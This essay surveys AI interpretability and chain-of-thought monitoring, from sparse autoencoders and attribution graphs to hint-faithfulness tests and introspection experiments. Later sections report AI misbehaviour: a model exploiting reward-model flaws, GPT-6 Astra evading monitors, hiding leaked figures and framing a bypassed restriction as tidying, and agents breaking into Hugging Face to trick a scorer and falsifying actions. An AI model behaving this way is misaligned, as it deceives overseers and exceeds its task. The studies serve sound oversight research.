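Suppose "Sacramento" scores 4 points below "Austin" in the Dallas run and 4 points above it in the Oakland run. If one patch to the Dallas run raises "Sacramento" to 2 points above "Austin", it has produced 6 of the 8 points of difference between the runs, or 75 per cent. The activations at that place therefore affect the answer. But the patch copies everything that differs between the two prompts, so the researcher does not yet know whether the state, the city or something else made the difference.

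*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical review of these methods, describes two ways interventions can mislead. A model may have several routes to the same answer, so when a researcher disables one, another makes up for it and the disabled part looks unimportant. A patch that changes only some activations may also open a route the model does not normally use, making a part that usually does nothing look important.

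### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers would like to patch one concept at a time, but if superposition is correct, the neurons do not separate the concepts for them. A sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" feature, is a small additional network that tries to do so. It turns a list of activations, a, into a much longer list of feature values, f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

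f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are tables and lists of numbers that training adjusts. In a common version, training makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over a large collection of texts:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f(i)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Programs keep the columns of W₂ at a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature values and enlarging W₂ to compensate.

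The earlier example of five concepts stored in two neurons shows what the penalty does. The activations for a text about a dog were 1 and 0. The autoencoder could rebuild them from the "dog" feature with a value of 1, or from "apple" and "rain" with values of about 1.6 each. The second option works because the effects of "apple" and "rain" on the second neuron cancel out. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the penalty is λ for the first and about 3.2λ for the second, so training favours "dog".

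Researchers who name a feature from the texts that activate it know only that a pattern is present in the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that pattern, they have to strengthen or weaken the feature, as OpenAI did.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder does not require the features the autoencoder finds to be ones the model relies on. Researchers usually cannot check whether they are, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial data from features they had chosen. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

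### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they had practical uses. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe using them to detect when users ask a model for something harmful. Some of these requests included jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to break its rules. The team fitted its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks.

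The linear probes were almost perfect even on the new examples, and the detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse. Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations improved the results but did not close the gap. The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on the new examples. An ordinary linear probe can draw on every activation, including ones that differ between the two sets of training examples for irrelevant reasons, and a detector limited to one or a few features should have less opportunity to do this.

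The autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in the data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could exploit this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well. It also found that combining sparse autoencoders with standard methods gave no consistent improvement over combining standard methods alone.

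Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They said their own result alone would not have justified this, but other groups had also had disappointing results, and the successes mostly involved rather artificial tasks. They still thought sparse autoencoders were useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argues that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better detector of harmful requests, because there was never a strong reason to expect a rule using few concepts to work better on new examples. He also thinks that a linear probe used only to sort prompts explains nothing about the model. If such a probe wins, he argues, the task did not require interpretability, which is bad news for the whole field and not just for sparse autoencoders.

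Another commenter on the post pointed out that the test began with a human idea of harm. The model may have a slightly different concept, and a good sparse autoencoder would find the model's version. Its features would then match people's labels less well but might better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested using the features to predict whether the model would refuse a request.

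This is a reasonable defence, but it also makes sparse autoencoders harder to test. Smith and colleagues accept that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, but they could not tell whether this explained the poor results or whether the autoencoder had missed a concept that was there. Either way, the linear probe was the better tool for detecting harm, which was their aim.

Marks thinks interpretability will be most useful where suitable labelled examples are unavailable. He and others worked with a program that had come to rely on gender when guessing people's occupations from their biographies. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found the features that concerned gender and switched them off, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later proved to work well too, and Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought.

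By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had, for the time being, given up on fully reverse-engineering models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the team now prefers work whose usefulness for safety it can measure on today's models. He cites Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

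### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect list of features would not show how they combine to produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to map the steps that lead to a particular token. Their map is called an attribution graph, and they build it as follows:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the work of the model's neurons instead of copying their activations. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
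2. For the prompt they want to study, they replace the neurons with these features and add correction terms for whatever the features get wrong. They also fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, as it was in the original run.
3. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later one.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This usually leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explains.
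5. They name the remaining features and group similar ones together.
6. They change some of these features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

The calculation in the third step is:

contribution of s to t = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of feature s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of the connections from s to t. If "Texas" has an activation of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 1.5, "Texas" contributes 3. If two other features contribute 2 and −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 4. The contributions add up this way only because the attention pattern is fixed.

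In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The graph for the Dallas question contained both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it did use the intermediate step.

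A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about how the model uses information, and the interventions are the evidence for it. The hypothesis can be wrong because the features might reach the same output as the neurons by a different method. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of single steps. The penalty on active features can encourage this, since a shortcut needs fewer of them. That would be a serious mistake in the Dallas case, where the question was whether there is an intermediate step.

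The graphs also hold the attention pattern fixed, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model, which writes one token at a time, improvised until the end of the line and then chose a rhyming word.

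The attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether these features influenced the line, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, "green" became a likely last word. The same change had no effect at the other tokens they tried.

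The features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" feature made "like" more probable, since "like a" can lead to a comparison with an animal. In 25 other poems, chosen at random, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, a poem that began with moonlight went on to describe "the path of a lone white rabbit".

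This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it. The interventions changed the original model, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on the transcoder being accurate. For a reader, the planned word is a hidden variable much like Ashby's Z, because it affects every word of the line but does not appear until the end.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there they explain only a small part of what the model did.

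Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has since published replications and extensions of the method by people from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. *What's the Plan?* (2026) tested many models with simpler interventions that did not require a transcoder, and these could also change which rhyme a model produced. The planning is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model or one tool.

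### Many explanations of the same network

An intervention can support an explanation without ruling out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the usual tests if someone checked them all. Checking them all is feasible only for a very small network, so they trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

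There is more than one way to compute XOR from simpler operations:

| x | y | x OR y | x AND y | x but not y | y but not x | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One recipe checks whether "x OR y" is true and "x AND y" is false. Another checks whether "x but not y" or "y but not x" is true. The two recipes always give the same result, but they use different steps.

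Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85 that made no mistakes. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations that fitted perfectly, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and then searching for neurons whose values matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so the same network passed the test for both.

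When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had only one interpretation.

Ashby's isomorphism limit applied to observers who could not open the box. Méloux and colleagues could see and change everything in their network, so they knew its weights and what each neuron did with its inputs. They still could not determine which simpler description of the network was right. Choosing the simplest did not help, because many were equally simple.

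XOR may be an unusually bad case because it has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this in networks that had to compute several operations at once, which had fewer explanations for each operation, at least up to four operations. A language model handles vastly more inputs, which should eliminate many explanations, but it also has many more parts from which to build them. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

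Having several correct explanations may be harmless if the purpose is only to control the model. If two explanations both imply that changing a certain neuron will stop a fault, an engineer can change it without choosing between them. The choice matters when they lead to different predictions for untested inputs.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond. A scan measures so many places that the signal in some will track the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

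*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment and reports a similar result in BERT, an older language model. The model was given random weights, so it had learned nothing, but when it processed 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones with some success. This is probably because even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so "awful" and "wonderful" remain distinguishable. The probe found real information, but not because the network had learned anything about opinions.

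The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on chance, such as which examples the researcher used, or how many places they searched before finding a match.
- *Misspecification*: none of the explanations the method allows fits the model well. For instance, a linear formula will fail if the model stores a concept in a more complicated form.
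- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by finding that a probe can read a concept and concluding that the model uses it.

Comparing a trained network with random ones can expose some of these errors. If a researcher runs the same analysis on 20 networks with random weights and the trained network gives a stronger result than all of them, the probability that this happened by chance is at most 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. This comparison would have caught the mistake with BERT. Shai and colleagues did a similar check when they looked for the fractal early in training.

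Such a comparison doesn't help with the XOR network, where all the explanations genuinely fit. The paper recommends trying more varied interventions to rule some of them out, and reporting all those that remain instead of picking one. It also recommends stating what kind of question an explanation should answer. In response to the objection that science should look for the one algorithm the network really carries out, the paper replies that this is possible only if the evidence can single out that algorithm.

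### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

An auditor may not need a complete or unique explanation of a model to discover that something is wrong with it. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to conceal an objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and learned to exploit some of them. It then began to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find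 it.

Four teams are too few to prove much, since they may also have differed in skill or luck. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more. In his exchange with the DeepMind team, Marks said that searching the training data by meaning had worked well in this test. He took this as a sign that interpretability was less necessary for the task than he had thought.

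Lindsey and colleagues later made attribution graphs for a model with the same objective. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When the researchers suppressed the features connected with flaws in reward models, it answered "vegetables" instead. To their surprise, these features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the topic was unrelated to the flaws. The researchers suggest that auditors could find a model's most ingrained traits by looking for other features that are always active in conversations.

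Lindsey and colleagues already knew the model's objective, so they had a good idea of which features to look for. An auditor of an ordinary commercial model would not know its objective, or whether there was anything to find. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be quite likely to miss a dangerous mechanism, so an audit that found nothing would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

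## Can a model say why it acted?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and used an attribution graph to trace how it reached the answer. The model used two sets of steps in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92 by adding rough values such as "about 40" and "about 60". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

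When asked how it had added the two numbers, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. That method works, but the model had used a different one.

The difference affects which mistakes to expect. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is ten too low. The model's method goes wrong if the rough total is off by more than five in either direction. A rough total of 89 would give 85, and one of 101 would give 105. Someone who believed the model's account would not expect it to answer 105.

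The model probably learned to add and to talk about adding from different examples. Its training data must have included many explanations of carrying by teachers and pupils, but few if any of the method the model uses. Ordinary training doesn't compare what a model says about its calculations with its activations.

Other models also seem to add in ways no pupil would describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. If the helix makes one turn for every ten numbers, a number's height on it gives its rough size and its position around the turn gives its last digit. Interventions showed that the models used the helix to add. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that works on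 circular representations of numbers, and introduces it with the problem of finding the month six months after August.

Claude also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. If a model writes out the carrying first, those words become part of its input and the answer may depend on them. A chain of thought is therefore a better place to look for the causes of an answer than an explanation the user requests afterwards. It can still be misleading, because a model may write a plausible argument but reach its answer in another way.

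### Tests with planted hints

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what in fact produced the output. The usual test works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

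In 2023, before companies trained models to reason at length, Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential test of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They reordered the answer choices in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always A. Models became more likely to choose A for a new question, but their explanations gave other reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to newer models that write a long chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each mentioned the hints in fewer than half of the cases where they had used them.

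*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the reasoning and the final answer separately in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read the reasoning would have learned of the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, compared with about 33 per cent for someone who read only the answer. Customers of hosted models usually see only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning that may leave the hint out. The rates varied widely with the model and the type of hint, and for some combinations more than 90 per cent of cases fell into the first row.

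These models look much more open in their reasoning than those Chen and colleagues tested, but the results aren't directly comparable because the models and hints were different. The standard for what counts as an acknowledgement may also have been different. For example, a model that writes "the note says C, but let me check" has mentioned the hint without stating that it followed the hint.

Chance also makes it harder to judge whether a model is reporting its reasons honestly. Suppose a model picks C in 10 runs out of 100 without the hint and in 60 out of 100 with it. The hint probably accounts for about 50 of those 60 answers, but nobody can tell which 50. A perfectly honest model would mention the hint's influence in only about 83 per cent of the runs that ended in C, and a researcher who expected 100 per cent would wrongly conclude that it was hiding something.

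Models also sometimes reach a correct answer through an illogical step without acknowledging it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models could recognise such steps by having each one grade its own earlier reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed one, while Qwen 72B did so in three out of ten. The paper presents this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors.

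Claude also reported illogical steps in 40 of the other 56 questions, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Still, flagging questions at random at that rate would catch all 13 only about once in 80 attempts, so Claude probably did recognise the errors. But a model that rereads its reasoning in a new session is in much the same position as any other reader, and recognising a mistake there doesn't show that it knew about the mistake while making it.

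### When a task requires written reasoning

A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, because it only has to pick the option the professor favours. On harder tasks, it is less able to avoid writing out its reasoning.

A model must compute each token in one pass through its layers. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, so a calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass, as a long proof probably has, must continue through the text. When Claude chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before writing the line, the choice fitted into a single pass, and a reader could not yet see any trace of it in the text.

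Researchers have more reason to trust a chain of thought when the model could not have done the task without it. Even then, the text may be misleading. The model might hide its intermediate results in ordinary-looking text, a practice known as steganography, or write out most of its work honestly but omit one small consideration that affected the result.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers some evidence for the argument. It builds on a 2025 set of tests by Guan and colleagues, in which one model, the monitor, reads what another model wrote and answers a question about what that model did. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and they generally did better when the chain of thought was longer. OpenAI found the same pattern, and no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside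 unrelated text.

But how much reasoning a task requires depends on the model. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI stopped it from reasoning in writing. Results from Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks the model can manage without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by the time a person would need. So the argument may still be sound but apply to fewer tasks with each new model.

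### GPT-6 Astra

According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the model had lower *monitorability* than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing, including whether it is misbehaving.

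OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the rate at which it detects the behaviour it is looking for by the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it never clears honest work.

OpenAI gave its monitors three views of the same runs. The monitors scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most lengths of reasoning when they saw only the chain of thought, and generally scored lower when they saw everything, including the actions. They scored higher for Astra than for Sol when they saw only the actions and answers.

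Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly so, and in several tests the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. The gap remained in a few tests. One added a patient's opinion to a health question to see whether it would influence the advice. Astra's advice shifted, but its reasoning justified the advice in a way that seemed independent of the opinion. In another, Astra got around a restriction in a programming task and described this as ordinary code tidying, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the restriction.

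The open-weight models in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* almost never acknowledged a hint in the answer alone. In the health test, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, even though Astra's reasoning revealed less. People who want to know what influenced a model therefore can't assume that its private reasoning always reveals more than its answer.

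A better score doesn't always mean a more open model either. In a test where OpenAI told the models to smuggle out confidential figures, monitors that saw only actions caught Astra more often than Sol. Astra was just as willing to conceal the figures, but it was easier to catch because it usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler tricks such as acrostics.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an extra rule about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Long chains are harder to control, so the company compared chains of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the share that obeyed the rule was:

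| Model | Reasoning that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

One question was which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and the models were told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol wrote briefly about William Clark, who served under President Reagan. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the correct answer. The computation that found the name took place in Astra's activations and did not depend on the text it wrote.

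Recalling a name needs no written steps, so this case doesn't contradict the argument about harder tasks. It does show that a chain of thought can be fluent and completely irrelevant. The irrelevance is obvious here, but it would be much harder to notice if the model had written a sensible but equally irrelevant argument about nineteenth-century generals.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has so much more control. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the content of the reasoning directly, and quite confident that a design change did not cause the increase. As Astra's control grew, so did its ability to do things without writing anything.

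The *Safety overview* adds that its evidence about evading monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol does. The caution about evasion is fair, since Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being noticed when told to, but that doesn't show it would choose to. The caution doesn't apply to the fall in monitorability, which also appeared in tests without any such instruction. In one evaluation, just telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

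Even candid reasoning can leave the cause of an action uncertain. The AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated security tests, where the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task. In its chain of thought, Astra often wrote that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only because it suspected a simulation, the tests are weak evidence of what it would do to real targets. The result is more worrying if the suspicion made no difference. The Institute could read these remarks but did not know how much the suspicion had influenced the attacks, so it began further experiments to find out.

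### The motive in the Hugging Face incident

Reading the reasoning was still very useful after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR evaluates AI models, and one of the three came from another group, Redwood Research. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

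The agents were taking a computer-security test, and many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR concluded that they seemed to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them, rather than to steal the answers. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any solution obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an investigator who knew only how the scoring really worked would have had no reason to suspect this motive.

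METR also used an AI program to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The program labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so most evidently had more than one reason. It labeled the main motive as understanding or gaining access to the scorer for about 60 agents, and as solutions or records for about 30. METR says these two main motives were often hard to separate.

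The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol because the transcripts were too long to read, and found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. Sol also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. METR noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out.

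The agents had falsified actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small experiments. They showed no similar interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. This makes the reasoning somewhat more believable as evidence, since the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and apparently did not expect it to read their reasoning.

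The messages support the same motive, and so do the agents' actions, since many had been working on ways to study or fool the scorer before the attack began. This evidence is all observational. A direct test would give new agents the same impossible tasks, tell some of them the truth about the scorer, and see whether they lost interest in learning more about it. METR could not do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

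The agents' reasoning also did not fully explain why they acted. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. METR attributes this to a belief that the stolen information would be useful and a general inclination to help other agents. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced that inclination.

### Planting a thought

A chain of thought is text, so it can show at most what the model put into words. Researchers have also asked whether a model can report on its activations directly. Conversation alone can't settle this, because models are trained on many descriptions of inner life and can imitate them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a way around this problem. The experimenters plant a concept in the model's activations, so they know what a correct report would contain.

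To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", they ask the model to tell them about bread, record its activations just before it replies, and subtract the average activations for other words:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

They then start a new conversation that does not mention bread. They tell the model that someone may have planted a thought in its activations, ask whether it notices one, and add the pattern at one layer while it answers:

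a(new) = a + s × v(bread)

If the strength s is too low, the model detects nothing, and if it is too high, its replies stop making sense.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the planted concept and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. When the experimenters planted nothing, the model never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. That is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, still far below 20. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the successes, because the model had to name the concept.

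The paper sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would lead to a different report.
- The connection must be internal. A model that keeps writing about bread, rereads its own text and concludes that it has bread on its mind does not count, because any outside observer could do the same.
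- The model must represent the fact that it has the thought, and not merely blurt the thought out.

Planting the concept tests the second condition. For the third, the paper relies on successful replies in which the model reported a planted thought before writing anything related to it. The paper did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly, but it ruled out some simpler explanations. Planted concepts might make a model more likely to say yes to anything, so the experimenters asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also claim to notice a thought just to talk about bread, so the experimenters gave it another way to do so by telling it to discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. It still detected the planted concept in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

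The ability depends heavily on how the question is asked. When the experimenters asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. The ability also depends on training. Models that had learned only to predict text detected planted thoughts no more often than they raised false alarms, and some versions trained to refuse fewer requests often reported thoughts that nobody had planted.

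### Where the invention begins

Even a successful report may be partly made up. In one trial, experimenters planted in Claude a pattern taken from text in capital letters. Claude reported noticing something related to loudness or shouting, which was close enough to count as correct. It added that the thought was "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. The experiment confirmed that Claude detected the pattern and roughly identified its subject, but the other details may just imitate what people say in stories about planted thoughts.

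A model can also detect an added pattern without being able to identify it. When the experimenters added random patterns that represented no known concept, the model sometimes reported a thought, though this took stronger patterns and happened in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "water", had no obvious connection with the patterns. In later tests, large open models could also often detect that something was odd but not identify it, and then guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple".

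In a further experiment, researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then filled in Claude's reply themselves with an unrelated word, "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally answered that it was an accident. They then repeated the test but planted the pattern for "bread" in Claude's activations from before the reply, and Claude tended to answer that it had meant the word. Planting the pattern after the reply had no such effect, so Claude seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether a word was its own.

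The model also explained why it had thought of bread, but that explanation had to be false, because the only reason was that the experimenters had altered its activations. In the same reply, it reported the altered activations accurately and made up their cause, which is usually what people want to know when they ask a model why it did something.

These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether Claude could report how it added 36 and 59. A planted concept is one strong, unusual pattern, and the model is told to look for it. The two paths in the addition are part of the model's normal processing, spread over many features and layers, and no experiment described here shows that it can put such a process into words.

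### Asking a second model

If a model can't describe its own activations, another model might be able to. Researchers have trained language models to take a model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. This could let an auditor ask about anything, instead of building a separate probe for each concept.

Like a probe, such a describer may report information that the model doesn't use. It can also fill gaps with plausible text. Because activations normally preserve the prompt, a describer could recover the question and then predict what a model would do with it. Given the activations from "36 + 59", a describer trained on human explanations might well describe the model as adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

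An intervention could expose the mistake, but comparing the description with the model's own explanation would not, because the two would match. A researcher might alter the rough-size path to give about 82 instead of 92, while leaving the prompt and the last-digit path unchanged. If the account from the attribution graph is right, the model should now answer 85. A describer that reads the mechanism should report the lower total before the answer appears, while one that works from the prompt will still describe carrying the 1.
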